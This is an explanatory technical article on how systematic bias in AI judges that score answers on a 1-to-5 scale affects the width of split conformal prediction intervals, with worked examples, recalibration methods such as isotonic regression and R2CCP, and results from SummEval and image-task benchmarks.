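# How systematic judge bias widens prediction intervals for automated grading

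## Judge scores, human labels and prediction intervals

Automated grading uses software to score answers that a person would otherwise have to mark, such as school essays, summaries of news articles or the output of another AI system. The grader today is usually a large language model, or a vision-language model if the answer concerns an image, and researchers call it a judge. The judge takes a rubric, a question and an answer, and returns a number, very often a whole number from 1 to 5. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), the rubric defines 1 as an answer that fails to address the request and 5 as one that follows it perfectly.

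The user cannot tell from a score of 4 alone how far a human marker might have disagreed. A prediction interval is a range, say 3 to 5, that should contain the human score for a chosen share of answers, commonly 90%. Coverage is the share of new answers for which the interval does contain the human score. The interval also has to be narrow to be useful, since a range of 1 to 5 on a five-point scale includes every possible score. Errors that a judge repeats on particular kinds of answer can widen the interval towards the full scale, even when they almost cancel out in the judge's average error.

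### Signed error, bias and noise

The human label is the score that one or more people gave the same answer. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) averaged three raters' scores for each summary, while the main benchmark of Kumar and colleagues has one annotator per answer. The signed error is the judge's score minus the human label, so it is positive when the judge was too generous. For example, if a judge gives 4 to an answer with a label of 3, the error is +1.

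That +1 can have several causes. One is bias, the part of the error that recurs when the judge scores the same kind of item again. A judge that scores every essay half a point too high has a constant offset of +0.5. A judge that scores long essays too high and short ones too low has a structured error, a bias whose size or sign depends on the item. Biases can be large. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models score 977 practice essays for a Brazilian exam on a scale from 0 to 1000, and the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. Yet the judges' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation cannot reveal a constant offset because it does not change when every score moves up by the same amount.

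Run-to-run noise is the variation in a judge's score when it grades the same answer again under the same conditions, such as giving a 4 on the first run and a 3 on the second. It arises mainly because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the pair. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the figure probably also reflects some bias towards whichever answer came first.

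Averaging over many runs reduces this noise but not bias. Sunkavalli found that repeated calls made a judge's essay scores stable, but in most comparisons they were still less accurate than a second trained human's. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating a fixed prompt measures only sampling randomness, not the effect of rewording the instruction. When a grading service uses the same wording for every answer, the effect of that wording recurs in every score, so it counts as bias.

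Label noise is variation in the human labels. A second teacher might give an essay a 3 where the first gave it a 4. The judge's signed error then rises by a point even though its score is the same. Since the interval has to contain the label that people actually gave, label noise widens it even if the judge is faultless.

### What the mean squared error contains

A common summary of a judge's errors is the mean squared error, the average of the squared signed errors. It splits exactly into two terms:

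mean squared error = (mean error)² + variance of the error

Each error is the mean error m plus a deviation d, so its square is m² + 2md + d². The deviations average to zero over the whole set of items, so the middle term does too. The average squared error is therefore m² plus the variance, which is the average of d².

The second term can include systematic bias as well as noise. Suppose a judge scores every long answer one point too high and every short answer one point too low, and half the answers are long. Suppose also that the judge returns identical scores on every run and the labels are free of noise. The mean error is 0 and the mean squared error is 1, so the variance must be 1, though nothing in this setup is random. A judge that scored each answer one point too high or too low at random, with equal probability, would produce the same three values. A judge that scored every answer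 one point too high would also have a mean squared error of 1, but its mean error would be 1 and its variance 0.

The variance term therefore includes structured error as well as noise. If structured error, run-to-run noise and label noise are uncorrelated, the variance is the sum of their three variances, and the total does not show how much each contributes. The way the literature uses the word "bias" can hide the structured error. Kumar and colleagues report "bias" as the mean signed error, overall and for each human score. The overall figure would be zero for the judge that mis-scores long and short answers in opposite directions.

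### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn a model's past errors into intervals for its future ones. The simplest member, split conformal prediction, goes back to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out in a form that carries over to a judge almost unchanged:

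1. Fix the judge, its prompt and its settings. Hold out n items with human labels that played no part in those choices. These items are the calibration set.
2. Score each item with the judge and compute the absolute error, which is the signed error without its sign.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α, such as 0.10 for 90% coverage. Sort the absolute errors from smallest to largest and take the one in place ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
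4. For each new item, report the range from the judge's score minus q to the judge's score plus q.

The textbook version first uses half of the data to fit a predictive model. An off-the-shelf judge needs no fitting, so every labelled item can go into the calibration set.

With n = 19 and α = 0.10, (19 + 1) × 0.90 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest of the 19 absolute errors. The following scores are invented as an example.

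| Absolute error | Judge score and human label | Items | Places in the sorted list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 2; 3 and 3 (three times); 4 and 4 (three times) | 7 | 1–7 |
| 1 | 2 and 1; 3 and 2 (twice); 4 and 3; 3 and 4; 4 and 5 (three times) | 8 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 3 and 1 (twice); 3 and 5 | 3 | 16–18 |
| 3 | 2 and 5 | 1 | 19 |

The error in 18th place is 2, so q = 2. For a new answer with a judge score of 4, the interval runs from 2 to 6, which becomes 2 to 5 because no label lies above 5. It contains four of the five possible labels. Width is the upper end minus the lower end, so k adjacent labels span k − 1 points and this interval is 3 points wide. For an answer with a judge score of 3, the interval covers the whole scale. The mean of the 19 signed errors is −1/19, or about −0.05, which looks excellent, but the mean squared error is 1.53, and practically all of it is variance.

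The absolute error is the simplest nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a candidate label fits the prediction. Any other nonconformity score can replace it, and the method then keeps every label whose nonconformity score is at most q. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the coverage guarantee holds for any score, but the choice of score largely determines whether the intervals are useful.

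### The coverage guarantee

The interval is guaranteed to contain the human label of a new item with probability at least 1 − α. The new item's absolute error is unknown, but if the item is no different in kind from the 19 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are sorted. With probability 18/20 it takes one of the lowest 18 places, and in that case it is no larger than q. The guarantee holds even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge makes larger errors, which increase q and widen the intervals.

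The same counting shows why very small calibration sets fail. With eight items and α = 0.10, the formula gives place 9, but the list has only eight errors. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, define q as infinite here, so the prediction interval includes every label on a 1 to 5 scale.

When scores are whole numbers, many errors are equal. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1) plus the probability that the new item's error ties with one in the calibration set. When nearly every error is 0, 1 or 2, a tie is almost certain, so this bound is too loose to be useful. The intervals may then cover well over 90% of labels and be wider than the target requires.

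"No different in kind" stands for an assumption that statisticians call exchangeability. Under this assumption, every ordering of the calibration items and the new item is equally probable, so knowing which item came last gives no information about its error. The assumption holds when all the items are drawn at random from one pool, but it may well fail when the calibration items come from one exam and the new item from another. Changing the judge can also break it. In Sunkavalli's study, all five comparisons between an older and a newer model showed a shift in severity, the largest of them 133 points out of 1000. After such a shift, the older model's errors on the calibration set are a poor guide to the newer model's errors.

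The probability in the guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that could have been drawn, and a small set can give coverage well below that average. For independent draws without ties, a formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues implies that a calibration set of 19 items has about an 8% chance of producing intervals with long-run coverage below 80%. With 500 items, long-run coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of only about 1.3 percentage points.

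The guarantee is also an average over all new items, so it need not hold for each kind of item, and more calibration data does not change this. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients. Similarly, if one answer in ten is very poor, a judge's 90% intervals could contain the label for only half of those answers and for a little over 94% of the rest.

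### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

Papers on judges often report a different kind of interval, a confidence interval for an average. *CyclicJudge* (2026), for instance, gives average judge scores over the 80 items of the MT-Bench benchmark, each with a 95% confidence interval. This interval is for one fixed unknown number, the average over all items that could have been drawn, and its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. A prediction interval is for the label of a single new item. More calibration items make the estimate of q more precise, but they do not make q smaller.

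In the invented data, a 95% confidence interval for the mean signed error of the 19 items is about −0.05 ± 0.6. With 1,900 items and the same mix of errors, it would shrink to about ±0.06, but q would stay at 2. An evaluator could then know a judge's average error to within a tenth of a point but still have little idea what label a particular answer would receive. Sheng and colleagues therefore warn against reading conformal intervals as classical confidence intervals.

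An average judge score can have a tight confidence interval and still be biased. In *CyclicJudge*, differences in offset between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance of the benchmark score at the default setting, so using a different judge could change the average substantially.

### Conformal prediction for judges

Sheng and colleagues applied conformal prediction to text judges in September 2025, using ratings of summaries and written reasoning. Kumar and colleagues extended it to judges of image tasks in April 2026. Liu combined the intervals of several text judges in *Robust Conformal Consensus* (September 2026).

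All three papers fit a function that predicts the human label from the probabilities the judge assigned to each score from 1 to 5, rather than simply using the judge's score plus or minus q. Using this prediction in place of the raw score is a form of recalibration. This affects how to interpret their results, because the function may already have removed some of the judge's bias before the interval widths are measured.

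## How the distribution of errors sets the width

When an interval is the judge's raw score plus or minus q, its width is 2q, and q is a single entry in the sorted list of absolute errors. The width is not calculated from the mean error or from accuracy, the share of answers on which the judge and the human label agree exactly. A judge can therefore have a small mean error and high accuracy and still have intervals that span most of the scale.

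### Width as a quantile

Write E for the signed error on a randomly chosen answer. The range from the judge's score minus t to the judge's score plus t contains the human label exactly when |E| ≤ t. To cover 90% of labels, t has to satisfy P(|E| ≤ t) ≥ 0.90, and the smallest such t is by definition the 90% quantile of |E|. For a general miss rate α,

width = 2 × (the 1 − α quantile of |E|),

before any trimming at the ends of the scale. The q of split conformal prediction is an estimate of this quantile from the calibration set, slightly on the cautious side. Le Bars and Humbert (2025), in *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression*, show that no shorter interval of this form reaches the target if the predictor is fixed. Anyone who wants narrower intervals must change the errors or the form of the interval.

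The form is quite rigid because every answer gets the same q. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) calls this a major limitation of the split method. On a scale from 1 to 5, the trimmed intervals vary in width only because some scores lie closer to an end. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, built such intervals for four language models that each graded 240 summaries on four criteria. At a 90% target, the average interval contained 2.82 to 4.99 of the five labels, or a width of 1.82 to 3.99 points, depending on the model and criterion.

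A quantile is insensitive to most of the list. Errors smaller than q could all shrink to zero, and errors larger than q could all grow to the maximum, and q would stay where it is. Here are two invented judges whose positive and negative errors balance, so that both have a mean error of zero:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Off by 1 point | 24% | 32% |
| Off by 2 points | 16% | 0% |
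| Off by 3 points | 0% | 8% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Mean squared error | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Untrimmed width at 90% coverage | 4 | 2 |
| Untrimmed width at 95% coverage | 4 | 6 |

Judge B has a larger mean squared error than the other judge, but its 90% prediction interval is half as wide. Its large errors occur on only 8% of answers, and a 90% interval can leave out 10%, so the interval doesn't have to cover them. A 95% interval can leave out only 5%, so it has to cover some of the large errors, which makes Judge B's interval the wider of the two.

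Real judges that match human labels about equally often can also need intervals of different widths. On the 14-task benchmark of Kumar and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human label on 32.1% of answers and LLaVA-Critic, a small open model trained for judging, on 32.2%. Gemini's mean error was closer to zero, at −0.05 against +0.38 for LLaVA-Critic. However, the published cross-tabulations of scores and labels imply that Gemini was wrong by three points or more on about 11% of answers, and LLaVA-Critic on about 8%. These shares fall on either side of the 10% miss rate, so q would be 3 for Gemini and 2 for LLaVA-Critic. After trimming, raw-score intervals would average about 3.4 points for Gemini and 2.7 for LLaVA-Critic. Gemini's errors were often large because it gave more than 60% of the answers a 1 or a 5.

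Kumar and colleagues report interval widths in the opposite order, 2.85 points for Gemini and 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic. They compute the intervals from recalibrated predictions, so the raw errors do not set the widths.

Because scores are whole numbers, the interval's width changes in jumps as α changes. On AesBench, a set of questions about the aesthetics of images, LLaVA-Critic came within one point of the label on 88.3% of answers, so a raw-score interval needs q = 2. At 91%, q would be 1 and the untrimmed width would be half as large. On Polaris, a benchmark of image captions, the same model agreed exactly with the label on 80.9% of captions and came within one point on 95.4%. The raw-score interval would have a width of zero at an 80% target and 2 points at a 90% target.

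### A constant offset

Suppose a judge adds the same offset b to every score, and the rest of its error follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The half-width t for 90% coverage then solves

Φ((t − b)/σ) − Φ((−t − b)/σ) = 0.90,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value lies below x. The solutions for a judge that is too generous are:

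| Offset b | Half-width t | Added by the offset | Labels below the interval | Labels above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.645σ | – | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5σ | 1.84σ | 0.19σ | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| σ | 2.28σ | 0.64σ | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 2σ | 3.28σ | 1.64σ | 10% | 0% |
| 3σ | 4.28σ | 2.64σ | 10% | 0% |

Small offsets barely widen the interval. When a judge is generous, its interval sits too high, so it misses some labels at the lower end but covers others at the upper end that it would otherwise have missed. These effects nearly cancel, so a small offset b increases the half-width by only about 0.82b²/σ, which is less than 0.01σ when b is 0.1σ.

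Once the offset b reaches about σ, practically all the misses are at the lower end, so a larger offset can't remove many more at the upper end. The half-width is then close to b + 1.28σ, where 1.28σ is the distance from the mean that leaves 10% of a normal distribution in a single tail. Each further point of offset adds one point to the half-width and two points to the width. On a five-point scale with σ = 0.5, the half-width is 0.82 with no offset, 0.92 with an offset of 0.25 points, and 1.64 with an offset of one point.

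These figures assume normally distributed errors, but the widening has an upper limit whatever the distribution. Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2024), in *Regression Conformal Prediction under Bias*, proved that a constant offset b lengthens symmetric intervals by at most 2|b|. For intervals built from absolute errors, this follows from |E + b| ≤ |E| + |b|. The offset raises each absolute error by at most |b|, so it raises the entry at a given place in the sorted list by at most |b|. The width is twice that entry, so it grows by at most 2|b|.

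This is an upper limit, and the true increase is often smaller. For normally distributed errors with b = σ, the width rises from 3.29σ to 4.57σ, below the limit of 5.29σ. But whole-number scores can reach the limit. If the judge in the previous section's 19-item example had scored every answer one point higher, the 18th absolute error would be 3 instead of 2, and the untrimmed width would rise from 4 points to 6.

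Treating the offset as extra noise and multiplying the root mean squared error by 1.645 can make the interval too wide. For b = 2σ, this gives a half-width of 3.68σ when 3.28σ is enough. Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, found that industrial users of measuring instruments did the same thing. They calculated that, for a nominal 95% interval and an offset of two standard deviations, this method raises actual coverage to nearly 100% but makes the interval much wider. A variant that takes the root of the summed squares of the offset and the finished half-width makes the interval too narrow, with coverage below 80%.

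### Symmetric and asymmetric intervals

With a large constant offset, a symmetric interval extends just as far on the side where there are hardly any labels as on the side where they lie. An asymmetric interval sets the two ends separately. Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, define both kinds and note that the symmetric one may be inefficient when errors are skewed. In terms of the judge's signed errors, the asymmetric version works as follows:

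1. Sort the n signed errors of the calibration set, keeping their signs.
2. Take a low entry ℓ, in place ⌊(n + 1)α/2⌋ (rounded down), and a high entry u, in place ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α/2)⌉ (rounded up).
3. For a new answer, report the range from the judge's score minus u to the judge's score minus ℓ.

We subtract because the label equals the score minus the error. The interval has width u − ℓ and still guarantees at least 1 − α coverage. Without ties, coverage can exceed the target by up to 2/(n + 1), compared with 1/(n + 1) for the symmetric interval.

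A constant offset does not change this width, as Cheung and colleagues also proved. Adding b to every score adds b to every signed error and therefore to both ℓ and u. The lower end becomes (score + b) − (u + b), which equals the old lower end, and b cancels at the upper end in the same way. The interval therefore keeps both its position and its width. For normal errors with b = 2σ, the asymmetric interval is 3.29σ wide and the symmetric one is 6.56σ wide.

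In an extreme case, a judge gives 3 to every summary and people give every summary 5. All the errors are then −2, so q = 2 and the symmetric interval around a score of 3 covers the entire scale. The asymmetric interval has ℓ = u = −2 and contains only the label 5.

Measurement scientists reached much the same solution earlier. Phillips and colleagues strongly recommend correcting a known bias, but they also consider instruments whose readings the user cannot change. For a reading y with known bias b and an ordinary half-width U, they propose the range from y − (U + b) to y + (U − b). Its total width is 2U, the same as for an unbiased reading. If the bias is larger than U, the range excludes the reading itself. They thought this would confuse users, so in that case they extend the range to the reading, which widens it.

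Asymmetric intervals need more calibration data because each end depends on a rarer kind of error. With α = 0.10 split equally, an asymmetric interval needs at least 19 items for both ends to be finite, while a symmetric interval needs 9. In the 19-item example, ℓ and u are the smallest and largest signed errors, −3 and +2, so the asymmetric interval is 5 points wide, compared with 4 for the symmetric one. If every score rises by one point, the symmetric interval widens to 6 points and the asymmetric interval stays at 5.

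Cheung and colleagues tested their results in simulations, on weather forecasts and on medical scans. In the simulations they used 1,000 calibration values, gave the predictions normal or skewed noise, and then shifted them by constants between −2 and 2. The symmetric intervals lengthened but stayed within the 2|b| limit, while the asymmetric ones kept their length. For the weather test they took temperature predictions, subtracted an amount that grew steadily over time, and recalibrated on a moving window of 1,000 points. Both kinds of interval kept their coverage, but only the symmetric ones grew, roughly in line with the drift. The added bias changed by only 0.2 within any window, so by design the test was close to one of a constant offset.

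The medical test is better evidence of how the method performs in practice, because its bias was not added by hand. The team reconstructed CT scans of 20 patients from a small number of X-ray images and used planning software to compute eight quantities for radiotherapy. They tested on each patient in turn, calibrating on the other 19. The reconstructions overestimated the volume of the right lung by about 66 cm³, and the asymmetric intervals for that volume were shorter for every patient, by 109 cm³ on average. For heart volume, the estimated bias was only about −20 cm³, and the asymmetric intervals were longer by 365 cm³ on average. Each method gave shorter intervals for four of the eight quantities. With 19 calibration patients and a 15% miss rate, each end of an asymmetric interval was set by the most extreme error on its side, so one unusual patient could make the interval much longer.

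Cheung and colleagues also offer a rule for choosing between the two intervals. Under this rule, the asymmetric interval should be shorter if, without bias, it would be wider than the symmetric one by at most 2|b|. The rule was correct for all eight medical quantities. They present it as a guarantee, but their derivation replaces the actual increase in the symmetric interval's width with its upper limit, 2|b|. The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A small bias barely lengthens the symmetric interval, so that interval can still be the shorter one even when the condition is met.

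### Offsets that cancel

If the judge adds b to the scores of half the answers and subtracts b from the rest, with the same normal noise as before, the mean error is zero. But because the noise is symmetric around zero, |b + noise| and |−b + noise| have the same distribution. The absolute errors therefore have the same distribution as they would with a constant offset b, so the symmetric interval has the same width.

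| Judge | Mean error | Symmetric width | Asymmetric width |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 3.29σ | 3.29σ |
| +2σ on every answer | 2σ | 6.56σ | 3.29σ |
| +2σ on half, −2σ on the other half | 0 | 6.56σ | 6.56σ |

Asymmetric intervals do not help in the last row because the signed errors cluster on both sides of zero, and the interval has to extend into both clusters. Subtracting the mean error does not help either, since it is zero. A correction requires knowing which answers belong to which half, and recalibration has to find that information.

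The proof that offsets do no harm to asymmetric intervals applies only when the offset is the same for the whole data set. Cheung and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may vary with the input, and judges' biases often seem to. Microsoft's Phi-4, the third judge in the study by Kumar and colleagues, scored answers with a human label of 1 about two points too high on average and answers with a label of 5 about one point too low, even though its overall mean error was only +0.08.

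### A badly judged minority

A judge may also be accurate on most answers and badly wrong on one recognisable kind, such as fluent answers that are factually false. Take a judge whose errors are normal with σ = 0.5, except that it overscores some share of the answers by 2 points on top of that noise. At 90% coverage:

| Share overscored by 2 | Mean error | Half-width | Coverage of the overscored answers |
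|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.82 | – |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.96 | 2% |
| 8% | 0.16 | 1.12 | 4% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 1.30 | 8% |
| 15% | 0.30 | 1.79 | 34% |
| 20% | 0.40 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.64 | 90% |

When the judge overscores 20% of answers, the mean error is only 0.4 points, which an evaluator could easily accept, but the interval's half-width rises from 0.82 to 2.0. Every answer gets this wider interval, including the 80% that the judge scores well. For an answer scored 3, the interval covers the whole scale.

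The half-width grows fastest when the share of overscored answers is near the allowed miss rate of 10%. Below that share, an interval can miss nearly all the overscored answers and still meet its target. When 8% of answers are overscored, the interval covers only 4% of them. Those misses use up most of the misses allowed, so the interval must widen to contain about 97.5% of the other labels instead of 90%.

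If more than 10% of answers are overscored, an interval that misses all of them exceeds the allowed miss rate, α = 10%. For an overscored share p above α, the interval must contain at least (p − α)/p of the overscored answers, which is half when p = 20%. Their errors centre on 2, so covering half of them takes a half-width of 2. Raising the overscored share from 8% to 15% adds 0.67 to the half-width, slightly more than raising it from 20% to 100%. Without noise, the half-width would jump from 0 to 2 as the share passed 10%.

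This threshold depends as much on the user's coverage target as on the judge. Suppose 8% of answers are overscored. Raising the target from 90% to 95% lowers the allowed miss rate from 10% to 5%, which is below the overscored share, and the half-width rises from 1.12 to 1.84. Without the overscored answers, the same change would raise it only from 0.82 to 0.98.

Calculating the half-width from mean squared error instead of the quantile can make it too small or too large. With 20% overscored, the mean squared error is 1.05. A normal distribution with that mean squared error and no bias would give a half-width of 1.69, which is 0.3 too small. With 8% overscored, the same calculation gives a half-width of 1.24, which is too large.

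Subtracting the mean error from every score only partly narrows the interval. In the 20% case it lowers the half-width from 2.0 to about 1.63, because the overscored answers are still 1.6 points too high and the others are now 0.4 points too low. Subtracting about 0.68, the best single constant, lowers it to 1.54. If the judge's user could recognise the overscored answers and subtract 2 points from only those, the half-width would return to 0.82.

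In the 8% case, subtracting the mean error increases the half-width slightly, from 1.12 to 1.15. The interval already missed nearly all the overscored answers, and it still misses them after the shift. The well-judged answers, whose errors were centred on zero, are now scored 0.16 points too low on average. Correcting a judge's mean error to zero can therefore widen its intervals.

Cheung and colleagues recognize that the mean can mislead when errors are skewed, and propose choosing the shift that makes the symmetric interval shortest. They argue that a simple search will find this shift, but they again treat the 2|b| limit as an exact increase, so their argument is less general than it appears.

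More broadly, Le Bars and Humbert point out that the fitted predictor with the smallest mean squared error is generally not the one with the narrowest interval. The two coincide if the errors have the same distribution for every item, symmetric with a single peak at zero. In one of their simulations, 95% of the errors came from a normal distribution centred on zero and 5% from one centred two standard deviations away. A linear model fitted by minimising the 90% quantile of the absolute error gave shorter intervals than ordinary least squares. When all the errors came from the first distribution, the two methods did about equally well.

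### Consistent and inconsistent errors of equal size

Two more hypothetical judges each have a mean absolute error of 1.01 points. The first scores answers one point too high on average, with normal noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5. The second has no bias, and its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1.26.

The first judge has narrower intervals even before correction, with a half-width of 1.64 against 2.08. Its absolute errors cluster around one point, so few are much larger than the average, while the second judge's range from almost nothing to well over two points. Subtracting one point from each of the first judge's scores reduces its half-width to 0.82, but no constant shift narrows the second judge's intervals.

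Kumar and colleagues similarly conclude from their image tasks that tasks with consistent errors have narrower intervals even if the judge is biased. LLaVA-Critic's mean error was larger on AesBench (+0.49) than on InfographicsVQA (+0.18), a set of questions about infographics, but its average interval was narrower on AesBench (2.08 points wide, compared with 3.50). On two other tasks, the larger mean error came with the wider interval. The mean error was −0.01 and the width 2.18 on MM-Vet, compared with +1.23 and 3.41 on DiffusionDB, a set of AI-generated images.

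The team calibrated each task separately and fitted the prediction to that task's human labels, so a constant offset within a task could add little to the width. If the intervals had been built from raw scores, the full +1.23 offset on DiffusionDB would have added to their width. LLaVA-Critic came within one point of the human label on 57.2% of the DiffusionDB answers, the lowest share of the 14 tasks. The fitted intervals there were still slightly narrower than those for InfographicsVQA, where the share was 69.3%.

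## Systematic errors that a correction removes

When a judge makes the same error consistently, its user can estimate that error from human labels and correct it before setting the interval width. With recalibration, the user computes q from the errors of the fitted prediction instead of the judge's own errors.

### From an offset to a label distribution

Suppose a judge scores 100 answers, 20 at each score from 1 to 5, and is too harsh on those it scores low. The table shows the average human label at each score and the predictions of three increasingly flexible functions. The last column gives the remaining bias, measured as the average squared gap between the prediction and the average label.

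| Judge's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human label | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | – |
| Raw score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Mean error subtracted | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 0.34 |
| Straight line | 2.12 | 2.76 | 3.40 | 4.04 | 4.68 | 0.08 |
| Monotone fit | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.004 |

The average score is 3.0 and the average label is 3.4, so the mean signed error is −0.4. Subtracting it raises every score by 0.4. An asymmetric interval would have the same effect without changing the scores. Most of the bias remains, because the judge's scores of 1 and 2 are too low by a point or more, while its higher scores are almost right.

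A straight line can also stretch or compress the scale. Here least squares gives a predicted label of 1.48 + 0.64 × score, so when two scores differ by one point, the average labels differ by only 0.64 points.

Isotonic regression, the usual monotone fit, requires only that the prediction never falls as the score rises. It starts from the average label at each score. Wherever a score has a lower average than the score below it, the method merges the two groups and gives both their joint average, and it repeats this until no such pair is left. In the example, scores 2 and 3 have averages of 3.2 and 3.0, so the method gives both 3.1. With only 20 labels per score, the drop from 3.2 to 3.0 could easily be chance.

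All these functions give answers with the same score the same prediction, and none can rank a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one. They correct the level and spacing of the scores without changing their order.

A predicted average also doesn't show how widely the labels vary around it. Suppose that 80% of the answers scored 5 have a label of 5 and the rest have a label of 4, while the answers scored 1 have labels of 1 (40%), 2 (30%), 3 (20%) and 4 (10%). The averages are 4.8 and 2.0, as in the table. A function that predicts the whole distribution of labels shows that an answer scored 5 needs only the range 4 to 5, while an answer scored 1 needs the range 1 to 3. With a single q, both intervals would be equally wide before trimming.

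### Separate items for fitting and for setting q

Recalibrating a judge requires one set of labelled items for fitting the function and another for setting q. The function partly fits the chance variation in the labels it is fitted to, so its errors are smaller on those items than on new ones. A function flexible enough to pass through every label would have no errors on the fitting items, so setting q on them would give a q of 0 and intervals that miss most new labels. Reusing the fitting items breaks the coverage guarantee because the function has been fitted to their labels but not to the new item's, so the new item is no longer exchangeable with them.

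Using the same items to fit the function and to set q lowers coverage, by an amount that depends on how flexible the function is and how many labels there are. If the function predicts the average label at each of five scores and the errors are normal, a nominal 90% interval covers about 88% of new labels with 100 items, but only about 80% with 20. Splitting the items between fitting and setting q restores the guarantee, but leaves fewer labels for each task.

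In *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024), van der Laan and Alaa proposed a method that avoids the split. For each label that a new answer could have, the method adds the answer to the calibration set with that label and refits the isotonic function. It keeps the label if the answer's error is not unusually large compared with the errors of other answers with the same prediction. Because the new answer affects the fit just as the others do, the method can use every labelled item for both tasks. Its guarantee is also stronger than the usual one, because it holds separately for each group of answers with the same recalibrated prediction. The method requires more computation, but on a five-point scale each new answer needs only five refits.

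### R2CCP

R2CCP, short for regression-to-classification conformal prediction, fits a whole label distribution. Sheng and colleagues tested it with eight other conformal methods and concluded that it struck the best balance between coverage and width. Applied to a judge, it works as follows:

1. Find the place in the judge's reply where the score appears, and read off the log-probability that the judge assigned to each score from 1 to 5.
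2. Feed these five numbers into a small neural network. The network divides the range from 1 to 5 into bins and outputs a probability for each bin. Training on human labels raises the probability of the bins where the labels fall.
3. Draw straight lines between neighbouring bin midpoints to get a density curve, which is high at likely label values and low at unlikely ones.
4. For each calibration item, look up the density at its human label. Sort these densities from lowest to highest and take the one in place ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ as the threshold. About 90% of labels then have a density at or above it when α = 0.10.
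5. For a new answer, keep every label value whose density reaches the threshold.

The values kept in the last step can form separate ranges, such as 1 to 1.35 and 2.02 to 3.1. Sheng and colleagues merge these ranges into one interval, here 1 to 3.1, which is easier to interpret but wider.

Sheng and colleagues give an example in which the judge scores a summary 4 for consistency with its source. The judge's log-probabilities correspond to about 52% for a score of 4, 35% for 3 and 12% for 2. The resulting interval runs from 2.2 to 4.4, and they recommend a final score of 3.

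The interval is not computed directly from the judge's score, so a repeated error in the score does not necessarily widen it. If a judge puts most of its probability on 3 whenever people give a 5, training links that pattern to labels near 5, and the interval falls near 5. The log-probabilities also contain more information than the score. When a judge gave the same summary a 5 on one run and a 4 on another, the intervals were almost identical, 4.61 to 5 and 4.63 to 5.

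Conformalized quantile regression, a 2019 method that lets interval width vary between items, fits the two ends of the interval instead of a distribution. For a 90% target, one function estimates the value that 5% of labels fall below, and another the value that 95% fall below. The nonconformity score is how far a label lies outside this range, and is negative for a label inside it. The method then moves both ends outward by q, or inward if q is negative. Because the method fits the ends to human labels, a constant offset in the judge's output doesn't affect these intervals either. With the fluency scores discussed below, the intervals were 1.44 points wide and covered 93.7% of labels, while R2CCP's were 0.95 points wide and covered 90.2%.

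### Fluency on the SummEval summaries

For SummEval, 16 systems each summarized the same 100 news articles, producing 1,600 summaries. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Two studies, one by Sheng and colleagues and one by Gupta and Kumar, used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B to judge these summaries and aimed for 90% coverage.

Gupta and Kumar's raw-score sets for fluency contained 4.76 of the five labels on average, a width of 3.76 points. Sheng and colleagues' fluency intervals, recalibrated with R2CCP, were 0.95 points wide. The table compares the widths for all four criteria and lists the mean squared errors that Sheng and colleagues report for the raw scores and the interval midpoints.

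| Criterion | Width from raw scores | Width after recalibration | Squared error, raw score | Squared error, midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 2.62 | 2.44 | 1.43 | 0.68 |
| Relevance | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.19 | 0.41 |
| Consistency | 3.48 | 0.61 | 2.07 | 0.47 |
| Fluency | 3.76 | 0.95 | 4.48 | 0.41 |

The two teams found almost the same widths for coherence and relevance, but the recalibrated intervals were far narrower for consistency and fluency, the criteria with the largest raw errors. Gupta and Kumar advise scepticism towards any model's scores for fluency and consistency because the sets for those criteria were the widest, but after recalibration the same criteria have the narrowest intervals.

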